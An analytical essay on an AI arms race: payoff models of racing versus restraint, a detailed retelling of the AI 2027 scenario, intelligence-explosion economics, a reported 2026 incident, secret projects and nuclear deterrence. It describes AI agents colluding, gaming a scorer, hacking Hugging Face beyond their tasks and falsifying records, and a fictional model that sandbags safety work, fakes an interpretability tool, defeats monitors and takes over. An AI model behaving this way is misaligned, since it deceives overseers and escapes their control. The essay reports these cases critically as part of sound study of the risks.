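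In the public-information case of Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a narrow lead always makes the leader less careful. The runner-up in that model can win only by taking more risk, whereas here it can also win by learning. Neither assumption is clearly right for AI, but together the models undermine any general rule that a bigger American lead is safer. Much would depend on whether China thought it could still catch up without cutting corners.

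Better safety methods can also make the race more dangerous. In one set of calculations by Stafford and colleagues, with fairly low enmity between the states, both states deployed the most powerful version of the technology they could build at every stage if each deployment had less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20%, both could hold back. An advance that cut the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore increase the overall danger by leading both states to deploy. Once both were deploying the most powerful version, further safety improvements did help. Stafford and colleagues warn against drawing general policy advice from the model, which assumes that states are sure disaster is worse than losing.

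### When the race is a game of trust

Katzke and Futerman argue that each state in a race to superintelligence would rather hold back as long as the other does, because winning could still bring war, loss of control or the end of democracy at home. They give a state a payoff of 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if *p* is above one ninth, or about 11%, so even poor verification of the rival's restraint would be enough to justify its own.

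The numbers are only illustrative, and their earlier example leads to a much stricter requirement. In that example, going ahead had a 90% chance of a good outcome, so stopping was better only if officials were more than 90% sure that China would also stop. Weak verification is enough only if the danger of racing is much greater than 10%. If the risks of war and a coup brought the total risk of going ahead to 60%, a 40% chance that China would stop would be enough.

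*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, calculates how dangerous AI must be for the race to become a game of trust. Let *W* be the value of winning with a safe AI, *D* the size of the loss if the winner loses control, and *q* the probability that this happens. If neither side builds, both get 0. Building alone is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is below 0 when *q* is above *W*/(*W* + *D*). Above that threshold, a state would rather not build as long as its rival doesn't. The threshold is 50% if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

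The essay replies to the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that a state could not risk restraint because a rival might build in secret and win. How bad it would be to lose affects how much trust a state needs. It does not affect the threshold for *q*, so it does not determine whether the game is one of trust. Suppose disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and *q* is 20%. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a state should hold back when it is at least 44% sure that its rival will. If losing is ten times as bad as that, the state must be at least 81% sure. Ash's worry therefore makes an agreement harder to reach, but not impossible.

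A reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* objected that winning might be as good as disaster would be bad, especially for a leader who hoped that superintelligence would save him from dying of old age. This would raise the threshold to 50%. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), on the other hand, argues that AGI would take power from its makers rather than give it to them. If this is right, *q* is close to 1 and a state has almost nothing to gain by building AGI, whatever its rival does.

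Restraint also requires both sides to see the danger. If the threshold is 10%, and American officials put *q* at 20% but Chinese officials put it at 2%, China would race even if it were sure that the United States would not. Knowing this, the United States would race too. Better safety could also backfire, as it did in the draft by Stafford and colleagues. If research reduced *q* from 15% to 8%, below the threshold, two states that had been holding back might start to race.

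### The case for racing

Aschenbrenner's case for an American race depends on the United States having a long enough lead to slow down at the critical moment and work on safety. He dismisses the alternative, a safety treaty, as "fanciful". He argues that governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling months behind might leave them behind for good. Each could break out of an agreement by starting an intelligence explosion, and each would fear that the other was about to do so.

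His case is reasonable if a decisive lead is possible and China will race regardless. Armstrong and colleagues' formula for public information makes part of it precise. The leader's safety equals the lead divided by enmity (Δ/*e*), up to a maximum of 1, so below that maximum, doubling the lead doubles safety. But halving enmity would have the same effect, and a race meant to widen the lead could fail to improve safety if it also increased hostility.

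The lead also has to provide more useful time for safety research than racing takes away. Suppose that racing brings superintelligence in three years instead of six and gives the United States a one-year lead. Researchers would then have one extra year in exchange for the three they lost. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that supporters of racing might reply that researchers can learn more about controlling superintelligence by studying systems that are nearly that capable, and that such systems could do much of the safety research themselves. One year with them might therefore be worth more than three years with today's AI. If so, it makes sense to race to the final stage and then stop, but only if the leader does stop, which may be difficult for a government that has spent years telling itself that every month counts.

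### Is racing self-defeating?

Katzke and Futerman call the race a "Manhattan Trap" because the premises behind it are also the reasons to fear war and loss of control. Their argument is strong against someone who wants to race because they expect a sudden, overwhelming advantage, but it doesn't refute someone who expects a smaller advantage or who thinks that even a very fast-improving AI would be easy to control.

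Even if racing is dangerous, the case for cooperation also depends on whether states can verify each other's restraint. Katzke and Futerman accept the finding of the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control is rare because inspections often reveal too much about a country's other weapons. They think that controlling AI in general would fail for this reason, since armies and businesses use the same systems, but that a project to build superintelligence would be easier to inspect because it would need enormous data centres that few civilian projects require. They add that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or use much less computing power.

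Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely less on the idea of an overwhelming advantage. They list five catastrophes that AI could lead to: a takeover by AI with the wrong aims, misuse by the people in charge of it, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual surrender of human power to AI. Solving alignment, the technical problem of getting AI to act as its developers and users intend, would by itself prevent only the takeover. If each catastrophe had an independent 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 23%. They concede that the risks may not be wholly independent. For example, an obedient AI is less likely to take over but more useful to a tyrant.

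Addressing several of these dangers requires laws, treaties and public debate, which faster AI does little to speed up. Much technical safety research tests whether a system is dangerous, but a government gains little from the test if it will deploy the system whatever the result. If racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it.

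Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoff tables don't show that a state should hold back. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3, racing alone 4, both racing 2, and holding back while the other races 0. To reflect the dangers, they reduce the value of both racing to 1. Each state still does better by racing, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. To change that choice, they would have to show that racing alone is also worth less than 3, which is plausible because a state can lose control of its AI without any competitor. Otherwise their argument depends on their further claim that states can influence whether their rivals race, through cooperation or deterrence. They are unsure what a state should do if it knows that its rival will race.

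They also doubt that winning would bring a decisive advantage, since a lead of one generation of AI might not be enough and rivals could keep up by training their own models on the leader's outputs. This weakens the reason to race, but also the Manhattan Trap, because rivals have less reason to attack a project that won't be decisive.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter whatever AI its adversaries use in war, rather than try to win the race or restrict its pace. In the models of trust, such preparation would make coming second less disastrous, so a state would need less confidence in its rival before holding back. How much it would help depends on whether any defence could work against a superintelligence.

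## How could a race end human oversight of AI?

A race could take away the chance to notice trouble and stop in time, even if no one decided to give it up. Leaders who accept some risk of losing control usually count on having that chance. AI could do more and more of the work of building its successors, until new systems arrived faster than people could check them. If the signs of trouble were ambiguous and a rival was close, developers might carry on for fear of falling behind. A system with aims they never intended could then gain influence over the laboratory, its security and eventually the government.

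AI already does much of the research at AI companies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites company figures showing that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, though Anthropic used its own models to rate this. The best systems can now finish research tasks that take experts hours or days. But they sometimes cheat or misreport what they have done, and GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve.

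As people do less of this work, they have fewer chances to notice faults and gradually lose the skill to recognise them. An engineer who approves two hundred AI-written training programs a day probably won't notice if one rewards the wrong behaviour, though they probably would if they had written it themselves. Chan and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to have AI check this work reliably instead. A system with the wrong aims could also pass the problem on by tampering with the training of the next one.

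### The vote in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how a race could end human oversight. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, competes with a Chinese one, DeepCent. By September 2027 OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human. The company runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed, and they make a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week.

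OpenBrain trained Agent-4 mostly to succeed at difficult tasks. A little of the training was for honesty, but the process could seldom distinguish honest answers from ones that only looked honest. Agent-4 has therefore come to value success and faster AI progress, and it treats its other rules as a nuisance. OpenBrain is about to let Agent-4 design the next model, Agent-5. This gives Agent-4 a better option than trying to escape from the data centre, so it stays and secretly works to make Agent-5 loyal to it.

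Agent-3, the older model that monitors Agent-4, detects that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when random noise disturbs its workings, as if it had been holding back. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also detect thoughts of deception and takeover during unrelated tasks. Each finding could be innocent, since large models often behave strangely for no known reason. The safety team wants to freeze Agent-4 and use Agent-3 to design something more transparent, even if it is less capable.

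After someone leaks the team's memo to the press, the government and the company set up a joint Oversight Committee. Worried researchers tell it that the whole project depends on a model that may be working against them. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is only two months behind. The chief executive suggests more safety training and better monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

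The extra training removes the warning signs but not the aims behind them, so the committee has misleading evidence that it solved the problem. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which gives the committee whatever will reassure it, including a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts. The tool passes every test but always reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. China offers major concessions in return for a pause, but the US president refuses because America is winning. Agent-5 becomes an adviser to most senior officials, and in 2028 it persuades the armed forces to rely on it by exaggerating the Chinese threat. The Chinese AI, which also has aims of its own, does the same in Beijing. In 2029 the two systems arrange a sham peace treaty that replaces both with a joint successor, which kills nearly everyone in 2030.

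According to the scenario, people probably had their last plausible chance to keep control in December 2027, when the economy was booming and nothing had visibly gone wrong.

The argument that won the vote is weaker than it sounds, because going back to Agent-3 would have slowed OpenBrain a lot but, on the scenario's figures, still left it moving faster than DeepCent. In August 2027, Agent-3 was already making OpenBrain's research 25 times faster, while DeepCent's AI made its research 10 times faster. In the scenario's second ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and staying ahead proves harder than those figures suggest. OpenBrain catches Agent-4 in contradictory lies and shuts it down, but DeepCent narrows the gap in the meantime. To keep OpenBrain ahead, the president has to close five other American companies' projects and move most of their computing power to OpenBrain.

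The assumption that a single American company dominates may also be unrealistic. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two American competitors, each only a month behind. A committee in that position would have even less time to investigate a warning, whatever China was doing.

### What *AI 2027* argues and what it assumes

The scenario argues for its pace of research in some detail and allows for bottlenecks. Agent-4's copies do as much thinking as 15 million people working at normal speed, but they make progress only about 50 times faster because OpenBrain lacks the chips to run all their experiments. The scenario also argues that monitoring would be limited. If OpenBrain uses 1% of its computing power for a monitor that needs a tenth as much computing power as Agent-4, the monitor can check only a tenth of what Agent-4 does.

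The account of Agent-4's aims is partly argued and partly assumed. There is good reason to expect training to reward answers that merely look honest, but much less to expect that hundreds of thousands of copies would share a plan to gain power and keep to it for years. *AI 2027* supports the second claim by comparing the copies to companies and bureaucracies, which also try to survive and grow. A system trained on short tasks might instead cheat at each one and have no plans beyond it.

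The scenario assumes that humans discover the plot, which works in their favour. According to a footnote, it is very plausible that nobody would catch such a system, in which case there would be no memo and no vote. The result of the vote is also an assumption, since the same committee splits 6–4 the other way in the other ending. The story shows how sensible people could make this choice, but it isn't evidence that they would. Later, AI talks its way into control of two governments and bargains with a rival AI. How plausible this is depends almost entirely on what one thinks a superintelligence could do.

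### Would AI research speed up that much?

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this idea in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2025), which Rendall and colleagues count among the strongest critiques. He argues that good ideas get harder to find. Economists have estimated, for example, that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also expects bottlenecks, because if AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only ten times as fast. Finally, he argues that capability may grow much more slowly than the resources put into it. Chess programs, for example, improved at a fairly steady rate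 over decades in which computing power grew exponentially.

Whether harder problems would stop an explosion depends on the returns to research effort, which economists call *r*. Roughly, *r* is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research put into it doubles. If AI does all the research, doubling the software's efficiency gives a company twice as many researchers. In the simplest model, each doubling then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, so progress slows. If *r* is 1.5, each takes 21% less time, so a first doubling of six months would be followed by doublings of 4.8, 3.8 and 3 months.

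Chan and colleagues cite estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They acknowledge that the data are limited. Computing power is also a serious problem, because larger models may need proportionally larger experiments. Nobody yet knows whether they do, but if so, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone could not cause an explosion.

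The simple model also can't be literally true. With *r* at 1.5 and a first doubling of six months, it implies infinitely many doublings within about 29 months. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth like this requires the time between AI generations to shrink rapidly towards zero. Training a large model can now take three months or more. If each generation kept taking three months but brought gains of two times, then four, then eight, progress would be faster than exponential but never infinite.

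That pace would still be far too fast for oversight. Inspectors who needed six months to examine a model would always be two generations behind. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that such self-improvement would make a leader only a few months ahead more likely to dominate all its rivals.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* whether AI progress could now speed up without growth in the number of researchers or chips. In their basic model, better algorithms change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they also make AI more capable, which helps with the search. Suppose algorithms that are 1% better raise the rate of discovery by 0.4% directly and by another 0.3% through more capable AI. The total is 0.7%, which is below 1%, so growth slows. If the contribution from AI rose to 0.7%, the total would be 1.1% and growth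 would speed up.

On the available data, they find that AI progress would accelerate only if each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. Over ten points, gains of 15% per point would make research about four times as productive, while gains of 9% would make it 2.4 times as productive. The 9% estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, so it could easily be wrong, and they think the true figure has been rising.

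Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI might improve rapidly at AI research without improving much at anything else. A system that was excellent at coding but poor at dealing with people might be able to corrupt its successor, but it would struggle to win over a president the way Agent-5 does.

Anthropic's measurements, published in September 2026, showed no sustained doubling in the pace of AI development. This is evidence against an explosion already being under way, and Chan and colleagues do not claim that one is. They agree that the gains from automation are still below the threshold, but they think newer systems are approaching it, and they cite tentative projections that by mid-2028 AI will complete research projects lasting months. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what happens next. Their warning has drawn attention partly because its authors include Geoffrey Hinton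 and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who used to expect a gradual transition, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. His change of mind deserves some weight, although it is a judgement rather than a measurement of the risk.

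### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. They spent six days at the company and obtained about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

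METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a test of hacking skill in which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Mistakes in the test made some tasks impossible. Agents with these tasks looked for ways to cheat, discovered that they could communicate, and set up a message board. About 1,200 agents used it between 8 and 13 July.

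The agents organised themselves to an unusual degree. They divided the work into large projects to fool the automated scorer, and one agent gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Within hours they had a way to produce the correct answers, but they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. About 700 agents joined the attack, although they recognised in their recorded reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. Agents also falsified small parts of about 7% of the records that the investigators evaluated.

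Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, according to its technical report.

METR's account has limits. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, although METR says the report discloses any removal that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for most of the analysis of what the AI had done.

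The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found similar behaviour under more controlled conditions. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that AISI had tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards turned off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. These results suggest that a more capable model can be worse at staying within its instructions. They don't show how often Astra would misbehave in ordinary use, because the public version has safeguards.

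OpenAI has also acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its earlier models. Overseers rely heavily on a model's written reasoning to learn what it is trying to do. If that reasoning reveals less, they have to judge the model by its actions, often after the damage is done. Pachocki wrote in a September post that AI is becoming harder for people to understand and control, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026).

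### From an escape to a permanent loss of control

The Hugging Face attack shows that AI agents can pursue aims their developers didn't intend, cooperate on a large scale, and interfere with the records people use to check them, all for days without the developer stopping them. Before July, a sceptic could have called each of these speculation. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

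The attack is much weaker evidence that humans could lose control permanently. The agents were only trying to pass a test, and their activity died down after many of their runs ended. To escape control permanently, they would have needed computers that OpenAI could not switch off, a way to keep paying for or stealing more of them, and the ability to withstand efforts by governments and companies to remove them. Chan and colleagues think more capable systems might form lasting networks of this kind, but no incident has come close to showing it.

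A lack of incidents would not be reassuring either. In *AI 2027*, the dangerous system stays where it is, does excellent work and earns more trust. Agents that cheat clumsily leave evidence, but a more capable system might cheat only when it was unlikely to be noticed. In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one we will get.

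The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to establish whether particular training runs encouraged such behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, but the committee in *AI 2027* believed it had two months at most.

OpenAI's next actions are evidence that companies in a race do not always press ahead. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the company slowed its frontier development while it strengthened its safeguards. In September it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters. Pachocki expects laboratories to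 slow down voluntarily for safety.

These decisions were easier than the one in *AI 2027*. The attack had happened and had a victim, so nobody could dismiss it as a statistical oddity. A delay would lose OpenAI some business, but few people believed it would decide which country controlled the future. A harder test would be an ambiguous warning that came when leaders thought the race was nearly over.

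### How a secret project could escape public oversight

Even if AI stays under human control, the public could lose control of the people who run it. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race makes this more likely because it requires a government to build superintelligence quickly and in secret, without public input.

The Manhattan Project shows how a democracy can hide a weapons program from most of its own legislators. Congress funded the project, but the government told only a few congressional leaders what the money was for. In 1943 Harry Truman, who led a Senate committee on wartime spending, agreed to drop his questions about one of the project's plants at the secretary of war's request. He learned what the plant was for only after he became president in 1945.

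Courts would also have difficulty overseeing a secret AI project, because they can only decide cases that someone brings. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could only speculate that the government was monitoring them. A citizen harmed by a secret AI project might be in the same position, and the government could refuse to release evidence on grounds of national security.

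Overseers need to find out what an AI can do, what its operators have told it to do and whether its tests went badly. In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain has promised to show its models to British evaluators before deploying them, but it defines deployment as release to outsiders. Its most powerful models work only inside the company, so the evaluators don't see them. OpenBrain also dismisses or sidelines staff who sympathise with AI safety, for fear that they will talk to the press. Congress and the public learn of the danger only because someone talks to the press anyway. Chan and colleagues find a similar gap in current reporting laws, which either don't adequately cover AI that companies use internally for research or don't specify what companies must report.

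A small group with exclusive access to such AI could use it to gain power. Chan and colleagues suggest that the group might target important decision-makers with persuasion tailored to each of them. In the longer run, the group might need fewer people to cooperate, because AI could take over their jobs and might obey orders that some people would refuse. Today, a president who wants to defy a court needs officials, police and soldiers to carry out the orders, and some of them may refuse, resign or tell a journalist.

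A government project would not necessarily be less accountable than a private one. A company can keep its research secret from all elected officials, whereas congressional committees supervise covert intelligence work. Committee members can see classified material, but they can rarely discuss it in public, and they rely heavily on the agencies to tell them what to look at. Chan and colleagues add that the wide spread of advanced AI could help preserve checks on power. This would help only if rivals and citizens got comparable systems before the leader had used its own.

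In the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, people keep control of the AI, but that control belongs to a small group of executives and officials under the president, many of them with large egos and conflicts of interest.

Secrecy can also make the AI itself harder to control. OpenBrain has only about ten experienced researchers inside the secret project working to make superhuman AI safe. In the ending where the committee votes to slow down, the company brings in several dozen more from outside, and the larger team finds the AI's lies that the original team had missed.

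## Could a lead in AI overturn nuclear deterrence?

A state that built superintelligence and kept control of it would still face rivals with nuclear weapons. If those rivals could destroy its cities whatever it did to them first, they would have much less to fear from losing the race and less reason to attack its project. Goldstein and Salib argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) that the winner would not rule the world if deterrence survived, and that the end of deterrence would endanger everyone.

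James Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive a lead in AI. In "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter in the Perry World House volume, he agrees with the strategist Thomas Schelling that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet it is fairly safe from invasion, and the United States has not been able to make it disarm. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome can win the auction.

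To overturn nuclear deterrence, the leader in AI would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before launch, block the order to fire them, or shoot down the missiles. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examined these routes in "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025) and in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They think deterrence will probably hold. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large AI lead could make a disarming strike realistic by the mid-2030s.

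### Finding submarines

One missile submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed a single boat could lose everything it hoped to gain. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines, which are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other underwater.

AI might find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, from detectors that sense a steel hull's effect on the magnetic field, and from satellites that detect wakes. Pimpale imagines a large constellation of radar satellites, and lasers that could find even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Because these would give only occasional sightings, underwater drones would have to follow each submarine. Winter-Levy doubts that anyone could field enough drones, since most have little endurance and cannot communicate far without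 revealing their position.

The defender could jam sensors, play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keep its submarines in waters it can guard. Fearon passes on a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. Enemy submarines could not follow them there, though satellites could still pass overhead.

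A submarine force has become vulnerable before. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Navy never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal, but the Soviet Union was slow to fix its submarines' vulnerability.

### Mobile launchers, and destroying everything at once

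Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks, which hide in tunnels and under bridges and netting. AI is already good at this kind of search, and it can help because satellites collect more images than analysts can study. An attacker would bombard the area where a truck might be, which grows with the time since the truck was last seen. At 60 km/h, a truck last seen half an hour ago could be anywhere within about 2,800 square kilometres. After ten minutes, the area would be only about 310 square kilometres, and roads would narrow it further.

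Most of the countermeasures are cheap. The defender can cover roads with netting, build decoy trucks and drive the real ones faster. In a crisis, it could also shoot down satellites, which would be much more provocative. Moving under cloud or at night would no longer help against Pimpale's radar satellites, because radar works through cloud and in darkness.

If an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 submarines and launchers, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all. With a 99.9% chance for each target, at least one would still survive about one time in ten. The failures might not be independent, since one fault in the targeting software could leave dozens of weapons intact.

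Fearon argues that even AGI could not reliably estimate the odds that a disarming strike would succeed, because the operation would have thousands of uncertain steps and nobody could test it realistically. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whose work Fearon cites, goes further and argues that no computer, however advanced, could solve the problem of combining so much sensor data. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go as far as Geist. Results of this kind usually concern exact solutions to the hardest cases, and an attacker might make do with approximate ones, although a disarming strike leaves little room for approximation.

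### Missile defence

An attacker would not need a perfect first strike if it could shoot down the missiles that survived. To do so, it would have to track perhaps hundreds of missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, distinguish warheads from decoys, and hit them all within about half an hour. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States was considering a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

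Defending against missiles has always cost more than building them. Pimpale gives the example of a $1 million missile that takes a $10 million interceptor to stop. He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by automating engineering and administration, while a country without such AI would pay as much as before. He argues that if interceptors cost $100,000, it would make sense to build them, perhaps putting tens of thousands in orbit.

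The tenfold cut he forecasts would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, but reaching $100,000 would take a hundredfold cut. Even a tenfold cut would be hard to achieve. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he uses, the direct cost of producing what they sold was between 31% and 51% of spending, so even if research and administration became free, production would have to become roughly 70–80% cheaper to bring the total down to a tenth. He replies that production includes a lot of engineers' time and that many expensive components are cheap to make. For example, a star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out its orientation, can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand. This is a good reason to expect large savings, but not necessarily tenfold ones.

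Decoys would make defence more expensive, and so would basing interceptors in orbit, because at any moment most of them would be over the wrong part of the Earth. A much richer state might still be able to afford the shield, but its rivals would have years to watch it being built and could prepare other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. Fearon adds that a country unable to keep out smuggled drugs might not keep out a smuggled bomb. In 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields.

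### Attacking the chain of command

A state could also try to stop its rival's leaders from learning of an attack or ordering a response. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including warning satellites, radars and airborne command posts, and some countries have bunkers 700 metres underground that could survive a direct nuclear hit. AI cannot do much to help an attacker destroy bunkers that deep, but it might find flaws in the software that command systems use. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken command systems, and the hardest to assess from outside.

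The attacker would have to get into several separate networks and stay there unnoticed until the right moment. It could not test its malware on the real system, because the victim might mistake the test for the start of a war. Even a successful attack would probably work only temporarily, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons themselves in that time.

Fearon proposes disconnecting nuclear systems more thoroughly from other networks and protecting radio orders with printed tables of random codes. A superintelligence has no more chance than a person of breaking a code that is truly random, as long as the message and never reused. Such codes would not help against a jammed radio or a bribed officer. Some states have also arranged to retaliate without their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that Britain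 has been destroyed.

Pimpale agrees that hacking these systems outright is unlikely, but he thinks AI could confuse or delay a state's warning systems. He points to the software vulnerabilities that Anthropic's model Mythos found. A delay of minutes could matter a great deal if missiles fired on a low path from nearby submarines could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes.

### Weapons nobody has thought of

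All these arguments concern known technology, but a superintelligence might invent something else. Fearon calls such debates "Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If AGI can have any power that physics allows, he argues, no policy can protect against it. He adds that racing for such power would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it. This last argument is weaker than the rest, because an American official who trusted the US government only slightly more than China's could still want the US to get it first.

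He therefore tries to set some limits on what any intelligence could do. It could not break the laws of physics, predict a choice that a general made by tossing a coin in private, or forecast events that depend on countless details it cannot observe. A brilliant weapon design would also need factories, suppliers and trained crews, and the people involved would have conflicting interests.

These limits rule out less than they seem to. Choosing a submarine's route at random prevents an enemy from predicting it, but doesn't help if the enemy can see the submarine. Automated factories could shorten the delay in production. The lack of a realistic test may be the most lasting obstacle. A president might still come to trust an AI that had been right about everything else, but he would then be relying on its honesty as well as its ability.

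Nobody can fully answer the objection, because nobody can list inventions that have not been made. A careful survey of physics in 1930 would have missed nuclear fission, which chemists discovered in 1938, and the United States used an atomic bomb seven years later. Lin and Trinkunas (2026) suggest in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the side under threat may be able to use the same technologies to restore the balance, though they acknowledge it is not yet clear how. Unknown inventions would probably favour the leader on average, since its AI would be better at inventing. That is a reason to take the possibility of a decisive advantage seriously, but it does not help estimate the probability, and a government could not plan a first strike around that possibility.

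Lalwani and Winter-Levy accept that deterrence could fail for a time if AI created new threats faster than rivals could adapt. Some breakthroughs would be easier to hide than others. Rivals would notice large networks of ocean sensors or missile interceptors, but they might not notice new software that was much better at reading existing satellite images. Mobile launchers therefore seem more exposed to a surprise than submarines. But the attacker's armed forces would also need time to test new systems and rewrite their plans.

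### How much damage is too much?

A state might be able to overturn nuclear deterrence without destroying every rival weapon. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale counts a lead as decisive if it lets a state disable all rival arsenals without suffering "unacceptable damage in return". Suppose a rival had 600 warheads, a first strike destroyed 90% of them, and missile defences stopped 80% of the rest. Twelve warheads would get through, so the strike and the defences would together have stopped 98% of the arsenal, even though neither was close to perfect.

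Many academic strategists would say this changes very little, because no goal is worth losing a dozen cities. American policy has long been that limiting damage is worthwhile, both because it makes American threats more believable and because losing two cities is much better than losing twenty. Winter-Levy says technology cannot settle this dispute, which is about what leaders would accept. The dispute explains some of the disagreement over whether a decisive advantage is attainable.

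Leaders have so far been cautious about launching a nuclear first strike. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years after 1945 and did not attack the Soviet Union. Pimpale thinks leaders might become less cautious if nuclear strikes killed fewer people. He argues that missiles that land within metres of their targets could carry much smaller warheads, so a strike that once would have killed millions might kill tens of thousands. But that estimate covers only the country attacked, and the attacker could still lose its own cities if its untested plan failed.

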